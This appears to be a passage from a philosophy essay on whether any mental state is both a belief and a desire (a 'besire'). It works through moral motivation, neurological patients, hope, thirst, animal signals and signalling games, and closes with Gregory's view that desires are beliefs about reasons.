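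If Nora did worse on the moral questions in particular, McDowell and his allies would have evidence that her belief had changed. If she did as well as before, the only sign of a poorer grasp would be that she doesn't visit, and "grasp" would have become another word for motivation. The reply would then save besires by redefining moral belief. A Humean could accept the new definition and say that Nora still has an ordinary belief that she ought to visit but has lost a desire.

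Simon Blackburn's objection to besires, which Edwards discusses, is about what we can criticise people for. In the example, some boys at a boarding school tease a shy newcomer. We want to say that they saw perfectly well how shy he was and reacted cruelly. Blackburn argues that if perception and attitude form a single state, we can say only that the boys lacked the state that kinder boys have. Edwards replies by imagining a teacher who asks the boys why they tease him. They say that he looks down when people approach, blushes easily and is quiet, and she can then criticise their attitude to these things.

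Edwards is right that the teacher can still criticise the boys who tease the shy boy. But the kinder boys could have given her the same description, so the besire cannot be the perception of shyness. A besire theorist has to place the besire in a further judgement, such as "we ought to leave him alone", and say that the boys who tease him don't make that judgement. This is plausible for some of them, but less so for a boy who says he knew it was wrong and didn't care.

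### Indifference without illness

Philosophers call someone like this boy an amoralist if he really makes the moral judgement but isn't motivated by it. In *The Language of Morals* (1952), R. M. Hare said that people like him use moral words in inverted commas. When the boy says that teasing is "wrong", he may mean only that the teachers call it wrong.

People with psychopathy might seem to be real amoralists. Jasser (2017) says in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* that prisoners with the disorder can accurately say which of their actions were wrong. However, the philosopher Michael Cholbi says that psychopaths seem unable to tell moral rules, such as one against hitting people, from conventional rules, such as one against talking in class. If so, Hare's account may be true of them.

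Nick Zangwill uses examples of more ordinary people. In *Externalist moral motivation*, he appeals to common observation and our own experience to argue that we can be indifferent to morality without being irrational, an argument he traces to Philippa Foot. According to Park, Zangwill's 2008 paper on besires describes two people who are equally confident that it is wrong to take a bribe. Neither is depressed, listless or irrational, but one cares more about morality and refuses the bribe, while the other accepts it.

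Edwards illustrates the same argument with one person at two times. On Tuesday John sees a billboard about poverty in Haiti, judges that he ought to give money to Oxfam, and is strongly motivated to do it. His phone battery is dead, so he puts it off. On Wednesday he remembers the judgement but is only slightly motivated, although his moral belief is the same. Zangwill reasons that if motivation were part of the belief, it should have stayed the same too. He thinks the best explanation is a change in a separate desire.

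Internalists often answer that a person who makes a moral judgement without being motivated by it must be irrational. Zangwill (2008) argues in *The indifference argument* that this answer fails. Whether he is right matters little for besires, because even if the person is irrational, they still have the moral belief without the motivation.

A better reply is that two equally confident people may still believe different things. The one who takes the bribe may be certain that bribery is wrong but think it about as serious as a parking offence. The difference in motivation would then come from a difference in belief. Zangwill can respond by adding to the example that they also agree about how wrong bribery is. Even without that addition, the reply is weak in John's case, since he need not have decided overnight that poverty matters less.

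Park rejects besires but thinks this argument doesn't refute them. Since beliefs vary in confidence and desires in strength, a besire could vary in both. Suppose both people are 0.95 confident that bribery is wrong. The first person's besire has a strength of 8 and the second person's 3, and each wants the money with a strength of 5, so the first refuses the bribe and the second takes it. The second person's moral judgement does motivate him, but less than the money does.

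### Two measures and one state

Park's reply makes it less clear that a besire is a single state. The strength of John's motivation changes while his confidence does not, so the state already seems to fail the separability test. Edwards defends other kinds of besire against Zangwill's argument, but concedes that a besire that is both a belief and a desire seems open to it.

However, independent change alone may not show that belief and motivation are separate states. A violinist can vary a note's pitch and loudness independently, though both belong to a single sound. But she can't reduce the loudness to zero and keep the pitch, because then there is no note. Similarly, if a besire's motivational strength fell to zero, the belief would have to disappear too.

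This has an odd result. Suppose that John's motivation to give to Oxfam falls over five days from 8 to 4, 2, 1 and then 0, while he learns nothing new about Oxfam or poverty. For the first four days his confidence that he ought to give is 0.95. On the fifth day he would have to stop believing it altogether, even if he still answered every question about it as he had the day before, and beliefs don't normally disappear like that without new evidence.

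A besire theorist could say instead that John's motivation never quite reaches zero while he has the belief. But then she has to explain why it can fall that low but no lower. In the case of the violin, the explanation is that pitch depends on how fast the string vibrates, and a string that isn't vibrating has no speed of vibration. She would need a comparable explanation for moral belief, and defining a besire as a single state doesn't provide one.

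### What a case about thirst can show

Park's own argument against besires uses the refrigerator case, in which having a drink removes the desire to open the door but not the belief that there is water inside. Park concludes that whenever the bodily condition that caused a desire to act on a belief ends, the desire ends too but the belief remains, so the two were never one state.

Someone who thinks moral judgements are besires can accept the example but reject the generalisation, because she does not claim that ordinary empirical beliefs are besires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such beliefs with judgements about what is good or what we have reason to do, which typically motivate us.

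Park also argues that the belief and the desire must be distinct because they have different causes, but this doesn't follow either, since different features of one thing can have different causes. The pitch of a violin note depends largely on where the player puts her finger, and its loudness on how she moves the bow.

Park's argument applies to moral judgement only if a bodily change can remove someone's motivation to save a drowning child while leaving her judgement that she ought to save the child. The wish to save a child does not come from a bodily shortage that a drink could relieve. Extreme exhaustion or a sedative might remove the wish, but that case would be like Nora's and open to the same replies.

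Park's broad definition of a moral besire makes such a case harder to find, because the desire it includes is not only a desire to swim out. An exhausted person who can't face the water may still shout for help. Similarly, in the refrigerator case, someone who has drunk enough would still answer truthfully if asked whether there was water inside. Park treats this remaining motivation as a new desire with a different content, but a besire theorist could equally call it the part of the old desire that survived.

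Park also suggests that neuroscientists might one day find a brain region that is active when people are motivated to save a child but not when they merely believe that saving the child is moral. In support, Park cites a 2011 study in which Sul and colleagues found that part of the motor cortex in rats was involved in both choosing and valuing actions. The rats were choosing between rewards, so the study has little to do with moral belief. Patients with brain damage provide more direct evidence.

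### Patients with ventromedial damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The best-known patient with damage there is a man known as EVR. He was a successful professional with a wife and two children before he fell ill in 1975 and surgeons removed parts of this region on both sides of his brain. His intelligence stayed high, but Jasser quotes a report that he needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some days just shaving and washing his hair. He could not keep a job and divorced twice. Yet when Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio gave him hypothetical social and moral problems in 1991, he answered them normally.

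In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies uses such patients to argue against internalism about moral belief. She argues that internalism is either too weak to be interesting or strong enough for evidence to refute. She says the patients have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them, which makes them "walking counterexamples" to the strong version. If she is right, they are also counterexamples to the view that moral beliefs are besires.

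Cholbi accepted that patients with ventromedial frontal damage understand moral concepts, reason well about them and lack moral motivation, but doubted that they have moral beliefs. They might be reasoning from suppositions, just as someone can work out that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that the patients give the same answers as other people to questions such as "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" To get an answer to that question from the "if" statement, they must also accept that enslaving people is wrong.

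Cholbi also argued that the patients are bad at working out what other people think, so we shouldn't trust what they say about their own beliefs. Roskies answers that he misread the evidence. The patients did poorly on a test about social blunders, which requires a sense of how a tactless remark makes someone feel. They had no difficulty with ordinary false-belief tasks, which test whether a person understands that someone else can be mistaken.

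Roskies argues that people need the ventromedial cortex to learn moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She thinks the region also connects moral thinking to the brain's emotional and motivational systems. Damage in adulthood breaks this connection but leaves the person's moral beliefs in place, while damage in early childhood prevents the person from acquiring the concepts properly. She compares the adult patients with people who have damage to the hippocampus, who can't easily form new memories but still remember their earlier lives and clearly believe what they remember.

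Her case needs the patients to have normal moral beliefs and no moral motivation at all, and both claims are open to question.

Later studies show that we can't assume that patients with prefrontal damage have the same moral beliefs as everyone else. Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported in 2007 that six patients were unusually willing to approve of killing one person to save several when the killing was direct and personal, although many of their other moral judgements were normal. In *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010), patients judged failed attempts to harm, including attempted murders, more leniently than comparison groups did. These were plain wrongs, so the difference isn't limited to hard dilemmas. Roskies says that the patients don't seem to have lost the more basic ability to tell moral rules from conventional ones, but Jasser lists insensitivity to this distinction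 among the features of the condition. None of this shows that a patient doesn't believe that he ought to keep a promise.

The second claim depends on what researchers measured. In one kind of experiment, patients look at emotionally charged pictures, and their skin's ability to conduct electricity, which changes with emotional arousal, changes only slightly. Another common test is the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose cards from four decks. Two decks give large wins and even larger penalties, and the other two give smaller wins and much smaller penalties. Healthy players start with the first two and learn to avoid them, but the patients keep choosing them.

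Jasser points out that these tests were not designed to study moral judgement. She adds that the patients neglect their own interests as well as other people's, so the problem seems to affect practical life in general. A man who takes all morning to shave may want to get to work but be unable to organise himself. Similarly, a patient who breaks a promise may have had some motivation to keep it. Leary (2017) argues in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* that the evidence doesn't show that the patients are entirely unmotivated. She suggests that they form weaker judgements about what they ought to do when they are actually deciding, so their standing desires for larger and more immediate rewards outweigh those judgements.

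Leary's suggestion helps a besire theorist only if "weaker" means more than "less motivating". It could mean that the patients are less confident when they decide, which researchers could test by asking them. If the patients were just as confident as other people, Leary's explanation would face the same difficulty as McDowell's account of Nora.

Kennett and Fine, in *Could there be an empirical test for internalism?*, also maintain that the evidence Roskies cites does not undermine internalism. Roskies lists several defences they discuss, including that the patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only in Hare's inverted-commas sense, and that they are motivated after all. Kennett and Philip Gerrans later gave a reason to doubt that such patients are full moral agents, namely that moral agency requires the ability to imagine oneself in the past and in possible futures. *Metaethics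 and Mental Time Travel* replies that someone could make moral judgements without being a moral agent. This seems right about judgements such as "slavery is wrong", which need no imagined future. It is less obvious for judgements such as "I ought to visit him tomorrow", which matter here because a besire is supposed to motivate a person to do what she judges that she herself ought to do.

Yet judgements of that sort are poorly documented in these patients. They make statements about what is good, permissible or to be done, but Jasser says she has not seen accounts that use the language of "ought". She also says that a feature of the condition is difficulty getting from abstract moral claims about people in general to practical knowledge about oneself. In a better experiment, researchers would ask a patient, at the moment of choice, whether she ought to return money that isn't hers and how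 sure she is. They would then find out whether she would give up anything to return it, even a few seconds of her time. If she was sure she ought to return it but would give up nothing to do so, while still making similar efforts for things she wanted, she would be a much clearer counterexample than EVR.

### Why they usually go together

If no patient has moral beliefs without motivation, a besire theorist can appeal to how often the two occur together in other people. Cholbi thinks the best defence of internalism is that it explains this pattern. But Roskies explains the pattern by the way healthy brains connect moral thinking to motivation, and a connection of this kind can fail.

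Suikkanen gives an evolutionary reason why people might have such a connection. In one method of hunting, some people find the animals, others chase them and others release the traps. Releasing the traps is easy, so everyone would like to do it. If people can agree on who ought to do what, and if judging that you ought to chase makes you want to chase, the group will eat. Suikkanen argues that a judgement that motivates directly would do this more reliably than one that needs a further desire, and that evolution is therefore more likely to have produced it.

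A besire might be even more reliable, since it would not need a separate step, which could fail, to produce the motivation. Suikkanen considers the general idea that motivation is part of the judgement. He argues that some versions of it require mental states that our ancestors did not have, so evolution could not have worked on them, and that the others are either untenable given the evidence or amount to the view that the judgement causes the motivation. Whether the point about ancestors counts against besires depends on what simpler minds are like. If an animal's alarm call or hunger already represents something and moves the animal to act, evolution had besire-like states to work with long before anyone made a moral judgement.

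## Hope, hunger and animal signals as candidates

Much of the dispute over moral besires is about what counts as really making a moral judgement. Hope, hunger and simple animal signals avoid that problem, since nobody doubts that people hope and get hungry, or that hens call their chicks. Any of them could involve a besire even if moral judgements don't.

### Hope

Fileva's example in *A State of Besire* is a man who has self-published a novel, sold twenty copies and hopes to win the Nobel Prize in Literature. His hope is groundless. If he merely wanted the prize, nobody would call his desire groundless, so hope is open to a criticism that normally applies to beliefs. But a hope can also be fulfilled or dashed, like a desire. Fileva concludes that hope has both directions of fit.

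Smith counted hopes as desires in the broad sense. By his own definition they look more like beliefs, because a hope tends to disappear when its owner perceives that it hasn't come true. Once the committee announces another winner, the novelist can't go on hoping that he has won. To show that hope is desire-like as well, Fileva describes a man called Brown who believes that he will get a pay rise. His boss tells him he won't, and he stops believing it. Until he sees his next pay slip, though, he may still hope that she will change her mind. Fileva therefore revises Smith's definition:

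- A state is belief-like if and only if it tends to disappear in the face of evidence that not-p.
- A state is desire-like if and only if it tends to persist in the face of evidence that not-p.

Evidence can be strong without being conclusive, so one state can meet both conditions. Brown's hope persists after the conversation with his boss and disappears when he reads the pay slip.

The revised definition is too broad. Brown's belief that he would get a rise might have survived a gloomy remark from a colleague. The remark would have been evidence against the belief, but surviving it wouldn't have made the belief a desire. Suppose we count only persistence in the face of strong evidence. Brown's credence that he will get the rise might be 0.8 at first, 0.05 after he talks to his boss and 0 when he reads the pay slip. His belief that a rise is still possible survives the first drop and ends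 with the second, just as his hope does. Fileva accepts that hoping for something requires at least believing it is possible, so this belief could explain why the hope lasted as long as it did. In that case, the hope's persistence wouldn't be evidence that hope is desire-like.

Brown presumably still wants more money after reading the pay slip, as we would expect if his hope consisted of a desire for the rise and a belief that it was possible. Disappointment similarly consists of a belief and a contrary desire. Fileva replies to this kind of analysis with another example.

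Vera and Alex each get a lottery ticket for their birthday. Both believe they may win but probably won't, and both would like to win. Alex keeps thinking about what he would buy and looks forward to the draw. Vera thinks the chance is too small to hope, and she doesn't want to be disappointed. Fileva argues that hope must be something more than a belief and a desire, since Vera and Alex have the same belief and the same desire but only Alex hopes.

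The argument works only if the two people's beliefs and desires match in strength as well as content. "Unlikely" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in ten million, and Fileva accepts that people tend to hope more strongly when they are more confident or want the thing more. So suppose both put their chance at one in ten million and want the prize equally. They then differ only in what they think about and imagine.

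Imagining a win is not enough for hope. Vera could spend an afternoon writing a detailed story about a woman who wins the lottery without hoping to win herself. Hope doesn't require constant attention either. If Alex is too busy with a crisis at work to think about the lottery for a week, he hasn't stopped hoping. A better explanation is that Alex has a lasting tendency to think of his own win as a real prospect, whereas Vera resists that tendency because she wants to avoid disappointment. They would then have the same belief and desire about winning, but differ in another desire and in the habits of thought it controls.

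Someone could object that Alex daydreams because he hopes, so the daydreams can't be what his hope consists in. That may be right, but even if hope requires something besides a belief and a desire, the three need not form a single state. The belief and the desire can also each exist without the hope. Alex can still believe that he might win after he inherits a fortune and loses interest in the prize, and he can still wish that he had won after he loses the draw. Fileva could say that this belief and this desire only accompanied the hope and were never parts of it, but then it is hard to say what the hope represented, or what it moved Alex to do, that they didn't.

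The lottery also raises a problem about groundless hopes. Alex's chance may be no better than the novelist's, yet his hope doesn't seem groundless in the same way. One explanation is that Alex knows how small his chance is, while the novelist overrates his. If so, the novelist's mistake is in his belief about his chances, and a Humean can accept the criticism without granting that hope has a belief's direction of fit.

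### Hunger and thirst

Hume thought that thirst represents nothing. In the *Treatise* he says that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or being more than five feet tall does.

On another view, thirst is a perceptual experience of a bodily need. Just as seeing a cup presents it as in front of you, feeling thirsty presents your body as needing water. In the 1980s, Dennis Stampe suggested something like this for desires in general and compared them with proprioception, the sense of where your limbs are. The view is more plausible if it covers only appetites. Hunger and thirst have distinctive feelings and are connected with bodily needs, whereas a desire to see your sister next summer has no particular feeling and doesn't correspond to any bodily need.

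If thirst is a perceptual experience, it can be inaccurate. A medicine that dries the mouth can make someone who has had plenty of water feel thirsty, much as a straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water. But thirst is also a standard example of a motivational state. A thirsty person is already drawn to drink and doesn't need a separate desire to motivate her. Thirst would therefore both represent a fact about the body and motivate.

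Critics of besires call them extravagant, ad hoc and incoherent. If the perceptual view is right, these charges are hard to sustain against thirst. The view adds no new state to psychology, because everyone already accepts that thirst exists. It isn't ad hoc, because it rests on what appetites feel like and what they are for, and a person could accept it without any opinion about moral motivation. The charge of incoherence fails for the same reason it did for besires with two contents. Noticing that she hasn't drunk anything gives a thirsty person no evidence against her need for water, and drinking removes the need and satisfies the urge at the same time.

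However, perceptual experiences and beliefs respond differently to evidence. Suppose a hospital patient learns that her drip is giving her all the fluid she needs, but she still feels thirsty. If her thirst were a belief that she needed water, she would be contradicting herself, but she is no more confused than someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines and still sees them as unequal. Her thirst can be mistaken, and it normally varies with the state of her body, as a belief about her body should, but she can't be argued out of it.

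Thirst is probably belief-like enough to be a counterexample to the general claim that no state both represents a fact and moves its owner to act. It gives less support to the view that moral judgements are besires. People are supposed to revise their moral judgements when they hear a good argument, and thirst gives no reason to think that a state that responds to argument could also motivate in the way an appetite does. The comparison helps McDowell most, since he already describes moral knowledge as a way of seeing a situation.

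Thirst and hunger also have to pass the separability test. Losing one's appetite during a fever doesn't establish separation, because people who say they ought to eat may only know that they need food and not feel it. A clearer case would be a drug that removed all interest in food but left people as able as before to tell, from how their bodies felt, how long it was since their last meal. The part of hunger that carries information would then have survived without the part that motivates, and "hunger" would be one word for two states, as "disappointment" is. The perceptual view doesn't rule this out, since it is a claim about what hunger represents.

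### Signals that describe and direct

When a hen finds food, she makes a particular call and her chicks run to her. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that the call has both a descriptive content, roughly "there is food here now", and a directive content, "come here and eat". She named such representations after the pushmi-pullyu in the Doctor Dolittle stories, an animal with a head at each end. Her other examples include rabbits' thumps, birds' danger calls and the honeybee's dance, which represents where nectar is and sends other bees there.

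Millikan bases the two contents on a signal's proper function, which is roughly the effect that explains why animals have kept producing signals of that kind. The hen's call functions to bring chicks to food, so it directs them to come. But the chicks benefit from coming only if there is food, so the call also describes food as being there. A signal can have a function that it often fails to perform, just as the eyeblink reflex may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

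Millikan thinks the call is a more primitive kind of signal than a pure description or a pure command, not a combination of the two. An animal can use a pure description only if it can combine it with a representation of some goal, and it can use a pure command only if it has information about how to carry it out. Both require some capacity for practical inference. A chick that responds directly to the call doesn't need that capacity, because it doesn't have to form a belief about food, retrieve a desire to eat and work out what to do. Millikan therefore expects beliefs and desires to have evolved later, as specialised forms of states that once both described the world and directed action.

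A call or a dance isn't a mental state, so strictly it can't be a besire, but the state it produces in the animal that receives it might be. There is evidence that bees have an inner map of their surroundings and that watching a dance leads a bee to mark the nectar's location on it. Millikan says that if the bee uses the mark only to fly there and collect the nectar, the mark is a pushmi-pullyu representation too.

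But she also reports that a bee stays where it is if a dance points to a place where the bee knows from experience that there is a large body of water. It seems to compare the location with what it already knows before it goes anywhere. Perhaps the bee doesn't add a mark in the middle of a lake, in which case any mark it does add could still lead straight to flight. If it adds the mark and then ignores it, the mark describes the location without also acting as a command to fly there.

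Millikan thinks that people have such states as well, including intentions. If I intend to be in Leeds on Friday, the intention moves me to go to the station, and I also treat it as a fact about Friday when someone invites me to dinner. The two contents are the same, as they were for Ben and his window, but this causes less trouble here because the intention concerns the future. Seeing that I am not in Leeds on Wednesday is no evidence that I won't be there on Friday. But her account relies on the common assumption that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing that she will do it. A smoker who intends to give up but puts his chances at 0.3 seems to be an exception.

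Millikan makes a similar proposal about social norms, the closest of her examples to moral judgement. A child who hears "We don't eat peas with our fingers" learns what people do and what she is to do, and may not distinguish the two. But adults can distinguish them. An anthropologist can learn how a society eats peas without feeling any pull to eat them that way, and Millikan accepts that modern people can separate the two sides of a norm when they reflect on it.

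### A signalling game with two states and two acts

David Lewis invented signalling games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire meaning without a prior agreement. In the simplest version, a lookout can see whether wolves are coming from the north or the south, which are equally likely. A shepherd can't see them, and has to gather the flock if they come from the north and shut the gate if they come from the south. The lookout can raise a red or a blue flag, and neither colour means anything yet. Both get a payoff of 1 if the shepherd does the right thing and 0 otherwise.

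Suppose the lookout raises red for north and blue for south, and the shepherd gathers on red and shuts the gate on blue. They succeed every time, so their average payoff is 1. They do equally well if both swap the colours. If only one swaps, they always fail and their average payoff is 0. If the lookout always raises the same flag, or the shepherd always does the same thing, they succeed half the time by luck. Lewis called the two fully successful arrangements signalling systems.

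Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, describes how two players could learn such a system by drawing balls from urns. The lookout has one urn for north and one for south, each holding a red ball and a blue ball. When he sees wolves in the north, he draws a ball from the north urn, raises a flag of that colour and puts the ball back. The shepherd has one urn for each flag colour, each holding a ball marked "gather" and a ball marked "shut", and draws from the urn for the flag he sees. After a success, each player adds another ball of the kind he drew to the urn he drew it from. After a failure, they change nothing. Successful combinations become more likely as the balls accumulate, and the players can end up in a signalling system. The model doesn't attribute beliefs or desires to either player.

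Suppose they settle on red for north. The red flag can then be translated equally well as "wolves in the north" or "gather the flock". The lookout raises it only when the wolves are in the north, and the shepherd gathers the flock only when he sees it. The probability that the wolves are in the north and the probability that the shepherd will gather the flock are both ½ before the flag goes up and 1 afterwards. Huttegger (2007) says in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives* that signals in such systems refer to pairs of a state and an act. Franke (2012) describes their meanings in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning* as apparent hybrids of assertions and directives, and notes that Lewis had already seen this.

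This supports Millikan less than it seems to, because the game has too little structure for the two readings to differ. A signal in a real animal might have a single content that the model can't identify.

### What separates the two readings

Lewis suggested classifying signals by who has to deliberate. If the receiver has to work out what to do, the signal is indicative, meaning it reports a fact. If the sender works that out and the receiver simply acts, the signal is imperative, like a command. Huttegger applies this to vervet monkeys. When they hear the alarm call for a snake, they stand on two legs and look around, so they still have to decide what to do. When they hear the call for a leopard, they usually run up a tree at once.

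California ground squirrels have different calls for predators in the air and on the ground, but they sometimes use the aerial call for a nearby ground predator and the ground call for a distant hawk. Huttegger suggests that the calls make more sense as an urgent command and a less urgent report than as names for two kinds of predator.

In Huttegger's model, each player chooses whether to deliberate as well as what to signal or do. In one state, the players get a payoff only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts correctly without deliberating. In the other, the receiver has to deliberate and the sender must not. Each player has sixteen strategies. There are 54 pairs of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing alone, but only two in which a player who changed alone would always do worse. In Huttegger's simulations, populations always ended up in one of these two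 pairs, each about half the time. In both pairs, one signal counts as a command by Lewis's criterion and the other as a report.

When Huttegger relaxed the payoffs so that some failures to coordinate deliberation still earned half the full payoff, populations reached one of the two best arrangements in about 80 per cent of runs. In the remaining runs, one side always deliberated and the other never did.

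According to Chen, Kevin Zollman objected that Huttegger's account doesn't capture the difference between reports and commands. A report should settle what the facts are and leave open what to do, and a command should do the opposite. In Huttegger's best arrangements, both signals still settle both the facts and what to do. Franke objected that linguists don't identify imperatives by finding out who deliberated. Chen notes that this objection matters less for monkeys and squirrels.

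Zollman's own model adds a second receiver, so there are now two shepherds who have to do different things. If the wolves come from the north, the first gathers the flock and the second shuts the gate. If they come from the south, the shepherds swap jobs. The lookout can signal to each shepherd separately. One solution is to show both shepherds red for north and blue for south and let each learn his own response. Another is to show red to whichever shepherd should gather the flock and blue to the one who should shut the gate. The table gives the probabilities once a red flag is up, averaged over both shepherds where there are two.

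| Arrangement | Wolves are in the north | A shepherd who sees red gathers |
|---|---|---|
| One shepherd | 1 | 1 |
| Two shepherds, same flag to both | 1 | ½ |
| Two shepherds, a different flag to each | ½ | 1 |

If both shepherds see the same flag, a red flag is a report, because you can work out from it where the wolves are but not what a shepherd who sees it will do. If each sees a different flag, a red flag is a command, because you can work out only what the shepherd who sees it will do.

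The separation depends on averaging over the two shepherds. In the last arrangement, the first shepherd sees red only when the wolves are in the north, so the flag he sees is still enough to infer both where the wolves are and what he will do. The same is true of each shepherd in the other arrangement. Besires are supposed to be states of a single mind, so Zollman's distinction would apply to them only if one inner state reached several systems that used it differently, as when a memory of where food is affects both where an animal walks and what it guards.

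Chen separates reports from commands by giving each message two parts. In the shepherd example, the lookout raises a pennant along with the flag. The flag's colour shows where the wolves are, and the pennant shows whether their location settles what to do or the shepherd must also consider something only he can see. The same red flag can therefore be part of a command or a report. In Chen's simulations, players could learn to use messages this way, and did so in about a third of the runs that reached a fully successful strict equilibrium. Chen accepts that the pennant could also be read as another report, about whether the shepherd's own information matters.

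### Does every representation have two contents?

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that Millikan's theory implies that every representation is a pushmi-pullyu, meaning that it both describes and directs. On his reading, one system produces a representation and another system, which has some job to do, uses it. The descriptive content is the condition that must hold for the second system to do its job successfully. The directive content is the effect the representation is supposed to have, which is to make that system do its job. Since both kinds of content follow from the definition of a representation, there could be no pure descriptions or pure commands. Millikan's account was attractive partly because it seemed able to explain how these arose from simpler signals.

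The obvious reply is that a belief has no particular effect that it is supposed to produce. My belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can lead me to fetch it, lend it to someone or conclude that Susan has returned it. Artiga answers with the example of beavers, which slap the water with their tails when there is danger. Imagine that on hearing a slap, some beavers hide, some run, some attack and some stop to think. The slap still represents danger, because each of these responses is useful only if there is danger. But we can work out that it represents danger only by considering a definite set of responses that the slap is supposed to produce, and that set supplies a directive content. Millikan has since replied that Artiga misunderstands her position and leaves out central parts of it.

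On Artiga's answer, the signal's "command" is to hide, run, attack or think, whichever is best, which gives a beaver almost no direction. He allows that such signals may have much less determinate directive content than a signal tied to one response. If his conclusion is correct, it doesn't help the besire theorist much, because the belief about the umbrella would also have both descriptive and directive content. Humeans could accept this and still distinguish states that leave the choice of action to a separate desire from states that don't.

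Ward (2026) raises the opposite worry, that philosophers attribute directive representations too freely. On his account, a directive representation has to help bring about a particular outcome in varying conditions, and its contribution must not depend on any one behaviour. If the hen's call merely triggered running, as a tap below the knee triggers a kick, it would not represent a goal. We could test this by putting a fence between the chicks and the hen. If the chicks find a way round it, the call produces a state in them that directs them to a place and not just to a movement.

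Even then, the motivation might come from somewhere else. A chick that has just eaten may ignore the call. If only hungry chicks respond, the call may supply the location and hunger the motive, which would fit the Humean separation of belief and desire. A value estimate, a learning system's stored prediction of future reward, raises a similar question. Artiga cites Millikan's view that a rat's representation of a light can be a pushmi-pullyu even if the rat presses a lever only when it is hungry and the light is on, because what matters is how automatic the connection is.

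An experimenter could find out more by playing the call from one corner of a pen to chicks that have just been fed, then returning them to the silent pen when they are hungry. If they search that corner first, they have kept the information about where the food was, even though it didn't move them when they heard the call. If they search at random, the call may have given them no information separate from the urge to go. They may also have forgotten the location, so the experimenter would need to show that chicks can remember one for that long when they learn it in another way.

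## Theories on which desires are a kind of belief

If you want to visit Tonga, you probably think you have a reason to go. Most philosophers would treat that belief and your desire as two states, even if one caused the other. Alex Gregory thinks they are the same state. On his view, to desire to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. Every desire would then be a besire, and besires would not be a third kind of state alongside beliefs and desires.

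### Finding the right belief

Gregory's view comes from the guise of the good, the old idea that people want things only because they see something good in them. Aquinas and Anscombe both held versions of it. The idea leaves open whether a desire is a belief and, if so, which belief it is.

Humberstone (1987), in *Wanting as Believing*, proposes that wanting something is believing, roughly, that it would be nice if it happened. Calling it "nice" in this sense doesn't predict how anyone will feel. He rejects two other beliefs that wanting might be identified with. The first is the belief that the thing wanted ought to happen or is morally good. Someone can want a third slice of cake without believing either. The second is the belief that one would be happy if it happened. Here Humberstone borrows a counterexample from J. Gosling, in which an ailing parent gives up pleasures to save for his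 children's education. The parent wants them to do well after his death, although he doesn't expect to exist then, let alone to be happy about it.

Gregory identifies desires with beliefs about normative reasons rather than beliefs about goodness. A normative reason is a consideration, moral or not, that counts in favour of an action. The change helps with David Velleman's well-known counterexample, in which Satan wants to do things precisely because they are bad. Satan can believe that he has reasons to do evil without believing that evil is good.

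Reasons also vary in weight, and Gregory explains the strength of a desire by how weighty the person takes the reason to be. You can want a beer and also want to stay sober without contradicting yourself, since there may be a reason for drinking and a reason against it. (David Lewis's proof against desire-as-belief concerns a version stated in decision theory.)

In his book *Desire as Belief* (2021), Gregory compares desiring with disbelieving. To disbelieve that there are ghosts is to believe that there are none, so nobody needs to posit a basic attitude of disbelief. According to a review of the book in the journal *Mind*, Gregory thinks the word "desire" likewise picks out the attitude of belief together with a certain kind of content.

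Campbell (2018) defends an explicitly reductive version. Humeans who try to explain all our attitudes in terms of a few basic ones need at least two, belief and desire. Campbell thinks belief is enough. That would be simpler, but the theory loses some of this simplicity if it has to explain why beliefs about reasons can move people in a way that beliefs about snow can't. Gregory answers that guiding action seems to be the very point of beliefs about what to do. A Humean can reply that this is a good description of a belief and a desire working together.

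### The arguments from motivation and rationality

Gregory has two main arguments. The first is that only desires can motivate action, as Humeans claim, and beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate action, so these beliefs are desires. This would remove the conflict between cognitivism, internalism and the Humean theory, since a belief could motivate someone by being a desire.

Non-cognitivists can accept similar premises and conclude instead that judgements about reasons are desires and not beliefs. Gregory replies that only some of these judgements motivate. If I judge that Caesar ought to have crossed the Rubicon, I am not disposed to do anything. The same is true if I judge that my friend has a reason to call her mother, unless I also think I have a reason to remind her. So only judgements about one's own reasons seem to be desires, and it would be odd to treat them as a different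 kind of state from judgements about other people's reasons.

The *Mind* reviewer doubts the premise that only desires motivate. Suppose Cassandra asks Kunal whether he wants to help at a soup kitchen. He says he is exhausted and doesn't much want to, but he thinks he has most reason to help, so he goes. His belief seems to have moved him, not his desire. If we insist that he must have wanted to go in the philosophers' broad sense, the premise becomes true almost by definition, and a reader who doubts that desires are beliefs has little reason to think that Kunal's belief and his "desire" are the same state.

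The second argument is about rationality. In *Why do Desires Rationalize Actions?* (2018), Gregory imagines Evita, who prefers adventure to beer and beer to caffeine. She can climb in the Alps, tour a brewery or go to a café, and each option satisfies just one of these desires. It is rational for her to climb, and it is more rational for her to tour the brewery than to go to the café.

If Evita's desires are beliefs about reasons, Gregory can explain why rationality favours acting on them. He relies on a principle that he thinks everyone should accept, that rationality favours an action to the extent that you believe you have reason to do it. A common theory, that a desire is a disposition to do whatever you think will bring something about, does not by itself explain this. Evita is also disposed to squint in bright light and to trip when she is distracted, and there is nothing rational about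 doing either.

He thinks this also explains a long-running disagreement about whether what we ought to do depends on what we want. What it is rational for us to do depends on our beliefs about what we have reason to do, and so, on his view, on our desires. But what we have reason to do doesn't depend on those beliefs, because they may be false.

The explanation works only if the strength of a desire matches how weighty the person believes the reason to be. The *Mind* reviewer describes someone who strongly desires a latte and only weakly desires to spend the money on food for a homeless person. On Gregory's view, she must believe she has a weightier reason to buy the latte, so buying it is rational, other things being equal. Yet many people with these desires would say that the food matters more.

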